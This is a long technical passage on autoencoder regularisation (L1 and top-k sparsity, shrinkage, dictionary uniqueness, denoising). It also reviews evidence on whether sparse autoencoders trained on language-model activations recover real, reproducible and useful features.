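Ng (2011), in *Sparse autoencoder*, a set of lecture notes, gives each sigmoid unit a target ρ for its average activation, such as 0.05. If ρ̂ⱼ is the actual average of unit j over the training set, the penalty is

β Σⱼ [ρ ln(ρ/ρ̂ⱼ) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ⱼ))],

which is zero when every average equals ρ. Trained in this way on 10×10 patches of filtered photographs, 100 units became detectors for edges at different positions and orientations.

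The sigmoid copy of the plane keeps its activations near 0.5, so with ρ = 0.05 each unit adds about 0.49β to the loss. But the penalty depends only on each unit's average activation, and a small change to the copy avoids it. If each unit computes s(0.01x − 2.94), its activation stays close to 0.05 for every point in the cloud, so its average is on target even though it is never really off. A decoder with weights of about 2,100 can still recover x, and it turns (4, 2) into (4.07, 2.02). Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, criticise penalties of this type because they do not guarantee a sparse code for each input. Ng's cost function also contains weight decay, which rules out decoder weights near 2,100.

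The L1 penalty acts on each input separately. It adds the absolute values of the code to the loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |hⱼ|.

A penalty on the squares hⱼ² would make activations small but rarely zero, because its slope shrinks to zero as hⱼ does. The slope of |hⱼ| stays the same size until hⱼ reaches zero, so a unit that contributes too little to the reconstruction goes to exactly zero.

On its own, the L1 penalty has the same loophole as weight decay on the encoder alone. If we divide the code by c and multiply the decoder weights by c, the output stays the same, but the penalty shrinks by a factor of c. The four-unit ReLU copy encodes (4, 2) with activations that sum to 6. With c = 1,000, the sum is 0.006, and the network still copies its input exactly.

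The usual remedy is to fix the length of each decoder column, the list of weights through which one code unit affects the output. Lee and colleagues set an upper limit on the length. Olshausen and Field instead adjusted the lengths during training so that every weight kept the same variance. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the penalty that multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder column, so that rescaling leaves the penalty unchanged.

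Once the columns have length 1, the L1 penalty can differ between codes that have the same reconstruction error. If the cloud is bell-shaped and the ReLU units come in pairs, the average sum of activations is 3.19 for the principal coordinates, 3.57 for the raw coordinates and 14.8 for the skewed code from earlier. The weight decay penalty is the same for the first two.

### Keeping only the k largest

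Makhzani and Frey replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active units. Their encoder computes Wx + b, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder uses the same weights. The selection is the only nonlinear step. Rescaling cannot defeat this limit because it doesn't change how many units are active.

Makhzani and Frey (2013) trained autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units on MNIST, varying k, the number of units kept active for each input, and tested the codes with a linear probe. The test error was 1.54% for k = 40, 1.35% for k = 25 and 2.10% for k = 10, compared with 7.20% on raw pixels. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, 4,000 units gave errors of 10.4%, 8.6% and 9.5% for k = 200, 150 and 75. The best possible reconstruction never gets worse as k grows, so choosing k by reconstruction error would not have found the best value for classification.

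The reason may be the size of the patterns the units learned, which can be seen in their weights. With k = 100, the units responded to small fragments of digits, which a linear classifier cannot combine well. With k = 40 they responded to longer strokes, and with k = 10 to patterns too large to split a digit into parts.

A denoising autoencoder had an error of 1.95% on MNIST and 9.5% on NORB in the same test, but Makhzani and Frey report only one noise level for it. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap on MNIST to 1.08% against 1.20%. They got slightly better results by keeping more units for classification than in training, three times as many on MNIST.

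### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty also reduces the activations that should stay. Suppose a unit has a decoder column of length 1 and the accurate activation would be v. The loss (v − h)² + λh is lowest at

h = v − λ/2,

or at zero if v is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a unit that should output 1 outputs 1/2, an example from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Researchers call this shrinkage.

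The L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each unit's activation, so which units turn off depends on the input, whereas weight decay treats every input alike. With λ = 1 and units along and across the diagonal, the code records which side of the diagonal a point lies on only if the point is more than 0.5 away from it. About 62% of the points in a bell-shaped cloud are that far away.

A thresholded unit, or JumpReLU, outputs z if z is above a threshold θ and zero otherwise, so it turns small activations off without reducing large ones. An ordinary ReLU unit can only remove small false activations by subtracting a constant, which also lowers the true ones. The table gives squared errors for three points, using the four units along and across the diagonal.

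| Rule | (4, 2) | (3, 2.8) | (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck of width 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Threshold, θ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| One active unit | 2 | 0.02 | 0 |

The threshold is harder to train. For almost every input, a tiny change in θ has no effect, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over all inputs does change, though, because a few activations lie right at the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* estimates this change from the activations in a narrow window around θ, and penalises the number of active units instead of the sum of their activations. The gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues gets a similar result by using one calculation to decide whether a unit is active and another to set its value, and applying the L1 penalty only to the first.

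Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by fixing which units were active and then searching for the activations that best reconstruct the input. The activations tended to rise with the L1 penalty but did not rise or fall on average with the top-k rule. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats the test and finds that the L1 autoencoder's activations rose by nearly a quarter, which closed 91% of its reconstruction gap.

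However, correcting the activations is not always enough. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, it closed only part of the gap between the L1 and top-k networks. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out that the L1 penalty may also have changed the directions that the units learned, which rescaling cannot repair. The top-k rule also has a drawback, since it gives every input exactly k active units, whether the input is simple or complicated.

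### When is a sparse code unique?

Bottlenecks and uniform weight decay determine a subspace but not the axes within it. Sparsity can determine the axes too, if the data are sparse. Suppose all the data in the plane lie on three rays from the origin, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with the first two equally common. One principal component lies along the diagonal, and the other is perpendicular to it and matches none of the rays. An autoencoder with three hidden units, one active per input, can reach zero error only if each decoder column lies along a different ray, which fixes the columns except for their order and length.

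Researchers call the set of decoder columns a dictionary. Even with a known dictionary, an input may have more than one code. If the columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), two active units can produce (4, 2) as 4 times (1, 0) plus 2 times (0, 1), or as 2 times (1, 0) plus 2 times (1, 1). The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, which is 3 here. If the spark is above 2k, an input has at most one code with k active units. The difference between two such codes would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and the decoder would map it to zero, so some set of at most 2k columns would be linearly dependent, which contradicts the spark being above 2k.

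Computing the spark is NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes, so in practice people use easier conditions. One is the coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two columns of length 1. The code is unique if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

For the three rays μ is 0.71, which allows k = 1. (Makhzani and Frey quote this bound without the factor ½. That version would allow k = 2, and the two codes for (4, 2) show that it is wrong.)

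An autoencoder has to find the dictionary as well as the codes. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) shows that, given enough examples, the same spark condition makes the dictionary unique up to order and scale. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) cites a theorem that requires a number of examples proportional to k + 1 times the number of ways to choose the k active units, which is about 3 × 10²⁴ for 10 active units out of 1,000. For dictionaries no wider than the input, other results require only about r log r examples for r columns, or several thousand for 1,000 columns. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* (2016) extends uniqueness to noisy data if the codes are diverse enough.

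*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that most such theorems assume a particular sparse process generated the data. The bell-shaped cloud has no sparse structure. If we replace the principal directions with two directions at 30 degrees on either side of the diagonal, the copy is still exact and the average L1 penalty is still 3.19, so the penalty does not favor either pair.

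The encoder is a further obstacle. Makhzani and Frey prove that a single pass finds the right active units if

kμ ≤ z_min/(2z_max),

where z_min and z_max are the smallest and largest true activations. With 10 active units and a largest activation five times the smallest, μ can be at most 0.01. But among any 1,000 directions in 784 dimensions, some pair has an inner product of at least 0.0166, so the theorem cannot apply to a code of this size for digits. The encoder may still choose correctly, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

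*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that the usual nearly linear encoder is not expressive enough to find the solutions the theory covers, and that it is poorly understood whether trained dictionaries meet the theory's conditions. Some theorems apply to sparse autoencoders themselves. *Enforcing Orderedness* cites a result that a top-k autoencoder with zero error has a spark above 2k, but trained networks generally keep some error. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves uniqueness even when the number of features is unknown, provided that each example contains only a few features and there are at least as many examples as features.

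### Dead units and data that are already sparse

A unit that is zero for every input does not learn, because its decoder column does not affect the output and a small change to its encoder weights would leave it at zero. Makhzani and Frey noticed this with a small k, when a few units came to represent groups of similar digits early in training and the others never became active. They started with k = 100 and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training, which gave every unit a chance to learn.

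Dead units become more common as autoencoders get wider. Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the internal activations of language models and found that up to 90% of the units died without countermeasures. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss that trains some of the dead units to reconstruct the error left by the active units. With these changes, only 7% of the units were dead in an autoencoder with 16 million units. When many units are dead, the code is much narrower than its nominal width, so comparisons between codes of the same nominal width can mislead.

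A sparsity penalty also fails to rule out copying if the input coordinates are themselves sparse. Olshausen and Field tested their method on artificial images in which each pixel varied independently and was usually close to zero. The learned patterns were single pixels, which is the correct answer for such data but also copies the input.

Real data can be sparse enough that a copy of it is sparse too. A typical MNIST digit has about 150 nonzero pixels out of 784, so a copy is fairly sparse, although a limit of 25 active units rules it out. In recommendation data like Steck's, copying the list of someone who chose 20 films out of 10,000 takes only 20 active units. The L1 penalty still favours a single unit for two films that always occur together, because that unit adds 1.41 to the sum of activations, while separate units add 2. For films that people choose independently of each other, the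 copy is the sparsest code.

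## Do sparse codes recover real features in language models?

Since 2023, researchers have trained sparse autoencoders mostly on the internal activations of language models. Each input is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model used in many of these experiments, computes 2,304 numbers per token at each layer. Nearly all of them are nonzero, so an autoencoder limited to about 100 active units can't simply copy them.

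People want such a code because the individual neurons of a language model are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a single neuron that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition. A layer with n neurons has room for only n perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. If each concept has its own direction and only a few concepts apply to any one token, the model can represent far more than n concepts with little interference. An activation vector is then a sum

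x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where the f's are the concept directions, m is much larger than n, and nearly all the a's are zero. For the token "Canada", Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, would expect the sum to include directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

The decoder of a sparse autoencoder computes a sum of the same form. Researchers hope that training will align the decoder's columns with the concept directions, so that each unit of the code responds to one concept.

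### The first results

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer and reported that it split the layer's 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reported features that were easier to interpret than those found by comparable methods. Training their autoencoders needed only unlabelled activations and orders of magnitude less computation than training the language models.

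They measured this with automated interpretation, which has since become a standard test. A language model reads the passages on which a unit is most active and writes a short description of what the passages have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict where the unit will be active in other passages, and the unit's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

Cunningham and colleagues also described an ambitious dream, a complete list of a model's features that would guarantee the model has no dangerous behaviour such as deception. Besides readable units, that guarantee would require that the list be complete and that each unit be active whenever its concept is present.

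Gao and colleagues then scaled the method up to GPT-4 and 16 million units. To test whether the reconstructions keep what the language model needs, they substituted them for the original activations and measured how much worse the model predicted text. With 128 active units and the same squared error, the top-k rule damaged GPT-4's predictions less than other ways of making the code sparse. The researchers were less confident about these runs than about similar ones on the much smaller GPT-2, but the results were consistent.

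### When the wrong features have the lower loss

The training loss compares the activations with their reconstruction and limits how many units are active. It does not depend on how the language model uses the activations. Any code that reconstructs as well with fewer active units has a lower loss, whether or not its units match the model's concepts. Such codes are easy to find because, in language, some concepts include others and many tend to occur together.

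In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied cases where a specific concept always implies a general one, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". A readable code would have a unit for each concept, and both would be active on the token "short". But the code can use one fewer active unit if the decoder column of the "short" unit points along both directions at once. The "starts with S" unit can then stay off for this word, and the reconstruction is still perfect. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

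Suppose the specific unit takes over a share δ of the general direction. When both concepts are present, the general unit has an activation of 1 − δ and the specific unit an activation of 1. The average sum of activations, which the L1 penalty charges for, is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

where p₁₁ is the probability that both concepts are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the general one is. In their toy data the general concept is present 25% of the time and the specific one 5% of the time, so the sum falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

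This calculation leaves the lengths of the decoder columns free. If we fix them at 1, the usual way to prevent rescaling, the specific unit needs an activation of 1.41 and the sum is 0.27, still lower than 0.30. They trained a small autoencoder on such data, and it learned the absorbed version. When the four concepts occurred independently, it recovered all four.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a real language model. One unit in an autoencoder for the third layer of Gemma 2 2B looked like a detector of tokens that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where F1 combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. But it was inactive on "short", where a separate unit for that word was active instead. The "short" unit's decoder column was only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first unit's,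 but its activation was about five times as strong, so it supplied about as much of that direction. Switching off the "short" unit reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than switching off any other unit. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" unit, switching it off had no significant effect.

Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and it was more common in wider and sparser codes. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases in which the general unit is completely off and a single other unit takes its place. Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a unit to detect something like deceptive behaviour, because the unit can look right on every passage a researcher inspects and still miss whole categories of cases.

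Feature splitting is a milder effect in which a wider code replaces one general unit with several specific ones, such as one for tokens that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a lowercase l. A researcher can still find the specific units and combine them. Designs that explicitly represent hierarchies of concepts, such as *Tree SAE* (2026), are meant to address both problems, and the first-letter task is now a standard test for them.

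### Too few active units

Distinct concepts that often occur together cause problems if too few units may be active. Suppose one concept adds (1, 0) to the activations and another adds (0, 1). A quarter of the tokens have only the first concept, a quarter have only the second, and half have both. The code has two units, and only one may be active on each token.

With one unit for each concept, every token with both concepts has a squared error of 1, so the average error is 0.5. If the second unit points along the diagonal instead, it reconstructs (1, 1) exactly, and the only remaining error is 0.5 on tokens with the second concept alone. The average falls to 0.125, but the code no longer has a unit for the second concept.

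Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this effect in a larger artificial data set with 50 concepts, 11 of them present on average. An autoencoder with 11 active units on average recovered the concepts exactly. With 5, it learned mixtures of them and had an error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a code built from the true concepts and limited to 5 active units. In a smaller experiment with 2 concepts present on average, they started training at the correct solution, and gradient descent moved away from it when they lowered the limit from 2 to 1.8.

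Concepts that rarely occur together also get mixed, with the opposite sign. A unit for French poetry might include a negative Harry Potter component, because the two rarely appear in the same passage.

These results undermine the usual practice of ranking sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error at a given number of active units. When that number is too low, a wrong dictionary ranks above the true one. Too many active units also produced mixtures of features, although many of the units were still correct. Training recovered the right features when it started with too many active units and then reduced the number, as Makhzani and Frey did for a different reason. It did not recover them when it started with too few, even when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later raised the limit to the correct value.

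For a real language model, nobody knows the correct number of active units. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder columns as a guide, since columns that mix the same concepts point in similar directions. In their artificial data, this average was lowest at the true number. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active units, and the codes also worked best for classification at about 200. Many published autoencoders have fewer than 100 active units.

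They warn that the measure is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one. There may be no single best value. In Chanin and colleagues' first-letter experiments, the units were cleanest when 25 to 100 were active, depending on the layer, and the results varied by letter.

### Different runs, different features

If a language model had one list of concepts and training always found it, two autoencoders that start from different random weights would learn the same features in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained both autoencoders on the same data in the same order, then paired their units to maximize the average similarity between partners. A unit counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder columns gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity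 of at least 0.7 in both cases.

For Pythia 160M, a small research model, 42% of the autoencoder's 32,768 units were shared between training runs. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 units, 30% were shared. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the units in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of these unshared units were still interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The unit matched to it in the other run responded to something unrelated. A single run therefore misses some interpretable features, though shared units scored higher on average.

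These results could mean that the features are arbitrary, or that the model represents very many concepts and each run finds a different subset. If each run found a random subset, wider codes should overlap more, but Paulo and Belrose found that they overlapped less. This is only weak evidence against the second explanation, because wider codes also reach rarer concepts, and the least frequently active units were the least likely to be shared.

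Longer training increased the overlap, and autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than those with the top-k rule. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used the L1 penalty and smaller codes had found over 90% of units in common. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

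### Language models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether readable units are evidence that a sparse code has found something the model learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. The codes had 64 units for each number in the input, with 32 active at a time.

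They scored 100 units from each autoencoder by automated interpretation. In the largest model, the trained and random versions scored nearly the same. As a control, they replaced each token's input vector with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer networks.

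One possible reason is that text is already sparse before a network processes it. If the input vectors are x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of concepts and D holds their directions, a layer with random weights W computes Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the sparse list z stays the same. An autoencoder can then find readable features that come from the text itself. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random nonlinear layers can make data look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

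The units of the random models were simpler. Most responded to only one or a few tokens, such as "papers" or "trainers". In the trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, for example to phrases about economic development. The average interpretability score did not reflect this difference, because a unit that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one. Other researchers found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

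### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and made parts of the autoencoder random. They first used artificial data whose underlying concepts they knew. Each input was a list of 100 numbers, formed by adding about 20 of 3,200 possible concepts, and the autoencoders had 3,200 units with 20 active.

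When all the concepts were equally common, the top-k rule recovered 99.9% of them. Three newer designs with softer limits on the number of active units recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the data. In one of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 concepts matched a decoder column with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Having the right number of active units is therefore not enough to recover the concepts.

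Real concepts vary greatly in how often they occur. When Korznikov and colleagues built this variation into their data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but top-k recovered only 43% of the concepts and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered concepts were among the most common. This follows from the loss, since missing a concept that occurs once in 100,000 inputs adds almost nothing to the average error.

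The problem was also harder than those with a guaranteed unique solution. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the coherence is at least 0.098, so the coherence bound can guarantee unique codes for at most 5 active units. The success of top-k on the first data set shows that recovery is sometimes possible beyond this bound.

They then tested three versions of the autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 code units and about 160 active. The first kept the decoder columns at their random starting directions and trained only the encoder. The second kept the encoder directions random and trained only the decoder and the activation thresholds. The third let the decoder columns move but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

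The table compares these versions with full training. Explained variance is the share of activation variance that the reconstruction captures. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the best unit for a concept, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing the code alters one fact without changing others, for example whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French.

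| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder stays near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

An autoencoder kept near its random start scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, and a fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that tests like this cannot show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They point out that among tens of thousands of units, some will match almost any concept by chance.

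The abstract's claim that the random baselines match full training is too strong. In the appendix, the fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30.

The version near its random start can also learn a lot. A column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a concept direction perpendicular to the start, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. In the version with a random decoder, the encoder still learned when each unit should be active. The version with a random encoder is the cleanest baseline, and its margin over guessing in the probing test was about 60% of the full autoencoder's. Most of the probing score may therefore reflect the number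 of units, but training adds something.

### Do the learned features help with anything?

Researchers can also judge the features by comparing them with other methods on a practical task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 data sets of yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. They trained five standard types of classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They also trained a linear classifier on the 16 or 128 sparse units that differed most between the two answers.

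For each of 113 data sets, one study chose the classifier that did best on validation data and measured its accuracy on test data, once with sparse-code classifiers among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced data, a sparse-code classifier was chosen for 14 of the data sets, but including these classifiers slightly lowered the average test result.

The sparse code was expected to help most when labels are scarce or unreliable. But it gave no meaningful average improvement with as few as 2 training examples, with one answer as rare as 5%, or with up to half of the labels flipped. On eight data sets whose test examples differed from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language, the sparse-code classifier often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations.

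A sparse code could only make the information in the activations easier to use, as the low-rank codes of Jing and colleagues did for digits with 100 labels. A language model's activations may leave much less room for improvement than raw pixels do, because they already represent many concepts in a form that a linear classifier can detect.

Results were also disappointing at first for steering, which means changing a model's activations to bring a concept into its output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that even simple baselines did better than sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues also list a March 2025 report by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. According to its title, the team got negative results on practical tasks and gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

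Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the AxBench comparison was not entirely fair. When they used labelled data to choose and describe the units, sparse autoencoders performed nearly as well as the benchmark's reference method, LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small changes to its weights. This shows that the learned features include useful steering directions. It is weaker evidence that those directions can be found without labels, although the units their pipeline chose from interpretations alone also had a surprisingly strong effect on the concepts in their descriptions.

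They also found that steering may not require very sparse codes. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that the earlier results were poor partly because the codes had too few active units. Steering with a unit that mixes several concepts pushes the model towards combinations that never occur in its training data.

Another reply is that classification and steering towards known concepts are the wrong tests. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends using sparse autoencoders to find concepts that nobody has thought to look for. A linear probe requires someone to name a concept and label examples of it, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces candidates without either. An incomplete list, or one that changes from run to run, can still be valuable for this purpose if researchers check each candidate by other means.

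A few studies cited by Kantamneni and colleagues had already found practical uses for learned features. In one, the features helped to find and remove bias from a classifier. In another, they exposed undesirable features in a model of human preferences. In a third, switching off learned features worked better than the alternatives for stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data were scarce. Each study examined a single example in detail, and Kantamneni and colleagues note that some compared the method with stronger alternatives than others did.

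## Why does corrupting the input make copying fail?

The denoising autoencoder changes the task, whereas bottlenecks, weight decay and sparsity limits restrict the network or its code. In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) damaged each input before the encoder received it, but compared the output with the undamaged original. A network that copies its input therefore copies the damage too, which counts as reconstruction error.

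Each training step starts with a clean example x and draws a random corrupted version x̃, for instance by adding noise to every input coordinate or setting some coordinates to zero. The encoder computes the code from x̃ alone,

h = s(Wx̃ + b),

the decoder computes x̂ = W′h + b′, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce ‖x − x̂‖². Whenever the same example comes up again, it gets a new random corruption. After training, the encoder receives clean inputs.

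Vincent and colleagues trained networks to restore corrupted inputs because they reasoned that a good code should change little when part of the input is missing, much as people still recognise a partly hidden object. To fill in the missing coordinates, a network also has to use the dependencies between coordinates, which copying ignores.

### The best possible output

Suppose the corruption adds Gaussian noise to the input, so that each of the d coordinates gets an independent random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ². A copying network outputs the corrupted input x̃, so its squared error is the squared length of the noise, which averages dσ². This is true of every copying network, including those that use the principal-coordinate code or the four-unit ReLU code. Shrinking the encoder weights and enlarging the decoder weights gets around some of the penalties, but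 it does not reduce this error because the network still reproduces the noise along with the signal.

A network can do better than copying because some clean inputs are more likely than others. Many different clean inputs could have led to the same x̃, and the network has to give one output for all of them. The point with the smallest average squared distance to a set of points is their mean, so the best output is

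r(x̃) = E[x | x̃],

the average clean input given the corrupted one.

For the cloud in the plane, take a direction with variance v and a network that multiplies positions along it by p. The direction adds

v(1 − p)² + σ²p²

to the error. The first part comes from shrinking the clean position and the second from noise that gets through. The sum is smallest at p = v/(v + σ²). With σ² = 1 the best factors are 0.9 along the diagonal and 0.5 across it, whereas copying has a factor of 1 in both directions. If the cloud is bell-shaped, this linear rule is exactly E[x | x̃], and no nonlinear network can improve on it.

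Suppose noise moves the point (4, 2) to (5, 1). A network that copies its input outputs (5, 1), with a squared error of 2, while the best network outputs (3.7, 1.7), with an error of 0.18. The best network has a lower error on average, but not for every corrupted input. If the noise moves the point to (3, 3) instead, the best network outputs (2.7, 2.7), with an error of 2.18, while copying gives an error of 2.

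| Noise variance | Factor along the diagonal | Factor across it | Average error of copying | Lowest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.02 | 0.0199 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 18 | 5.4 |

With very little noise, the best denoising autoencoder almost copies its input, although Vincent and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the denoising autoencoder "cannot learn the identity".

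The error for each direction has the same form as under weight decay on the product W′W, with σ² in place of λ. So a linear denoising autoencoder never removes a direction completely, and its code is as arbitrary as it is with weight decay. Denoising can make features easier to read only if the network is nonlinear. Vincent and colleagues call the nonlinearity crucial for initialising deep networks.

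### Pulling points back to the data

Vincent and colleagues explain the nonlinear case geometrically. They assume that natural data, such as images, lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input. Random noise mostly pushes a point off this surface, since most directions lead away from it. If 784-pixel images lay near a 20-dimensional surface, about 97% of the noise's squared length would be perpendicular to the surface. A trained denoiser moves such points back towards the surface, with larger steps for points further away. The code can then act as coordinates on the surface.

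A simple nonlinear example has data at two equally common points on a line, −1 and 1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the best output for a corrupted input x̃ is tanh(x̃/σ²). If σ = 0.5, an input of 0.5 gives an output of 0.96. Almost every input moves close to one of the two data points, whereas inputs from the bell-shaped cloud shrink uniformly.

Alain and Bengio (2014), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data-Generating Distribution*, turned this picture into a formula. They first write the best output as a weighted average of the points around the input,

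r(x) = E[p(x − ε)(x − ε)] / E[p(x − ε)],

where p is the probability density of the clean data and the averages run over the noise ε. Points where data are dense get more weight, so the output shifts towards them. For small noise the shift is

r(x) − x ≈ σ² ∇log p(x).

The gradient ∇log p(x) points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. A network trained only on examples ends up computing this gradient without access to the density.

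For a point in the cloud at distance v from the diagonal, the formula predicts a step of σ²v back towards the diagonal. With σ² = 0.01, the predicted step is 0.01v and the true step is 0.0099v. With σ² = 1, the predicted step is v, which reaches the diagonal and is twice the true step. The formula becomes exact for Gaussian noise of any size if we replace p with the density of the corrupted data, which has variances of 10 and 2 when σ² = 1. Vincent had already connected denoising to the gradient of this smoothed density in 2011, for networks of a particular form. Alain and Bengio's result holds for any sufficiently flexible network.

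Alain and Bengio tested the idea on points along a spiral in the plane, with 10,000 examples, 1,000 hidden units and noise of standard deviation 0.01. The arrows from input to output pointed towards the nearest arm of the spiral and shrank almost to nothing on the arms. They also shrank halfway between two arms, where there are no data, because the arrows have to change direction there. In the two-point example, the input 0 also comes back as 0. Low reconstruction error can therefore mean either that an input is typical or that it lies midway between typical inputs, which matters for anomaly detection. The spiral results vary from run to run, and Alain and Bengio show the two runs that looked best. In another run, where the noise was too small for training to cover the outer regions, the arrows far from the spiral were badly wrong.

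### Small noise, contraction and lookup

For small noise, the denoising error can be rewritten as a penalty. The output for x + ε is roughly r(x) + J(x)ε, where J(x) contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Averaging over the noise gives

‖r(x) − x‖² + σ²‖J(x)‖².

This is close to the loss of a contractive autoencoder, but the penalty applies to the whole network, not only the encoder. For a linear network, J is W′W, which is why the product penalty reappeared. The approximation is of little use for heavy corruption, such as erasing a quarter of the pixels.

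The formulas assume unlimited data. With a finite training set, a sufficiently flexible network minimises the denoising error by averaging the training examples, with weights that fall off quickly with distance from the input. With the three training points from the lookup example, (4, 2), (−3, −1) and (1, 2), and Gaussian noise of variance 0.25, the best output for the input (3, 2) is (3.99, 2), almost exactly the nearest training point. Corruption therefore prevents copying but not lookup, and the networks that Radhakrishnan and colleagues studied behaved similarly near their training examples even without noise. LeCun, and Gallinari and colleagues, trained denoising networks as associative memories in 1987. LeCun wanted to find out how many training patterns such a network could recall.

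### From denoising to diffusion models

A denoiser can also generate new data because it shows which way the density rises. Alain and Bengio drew samples by moving a point around at random and using the denoiser to decide which moves to accept. The samples they drew for data along a curve in ten dimensions looked like slightly blurred versions of the originals, as if some of the training noise had stayed in them.

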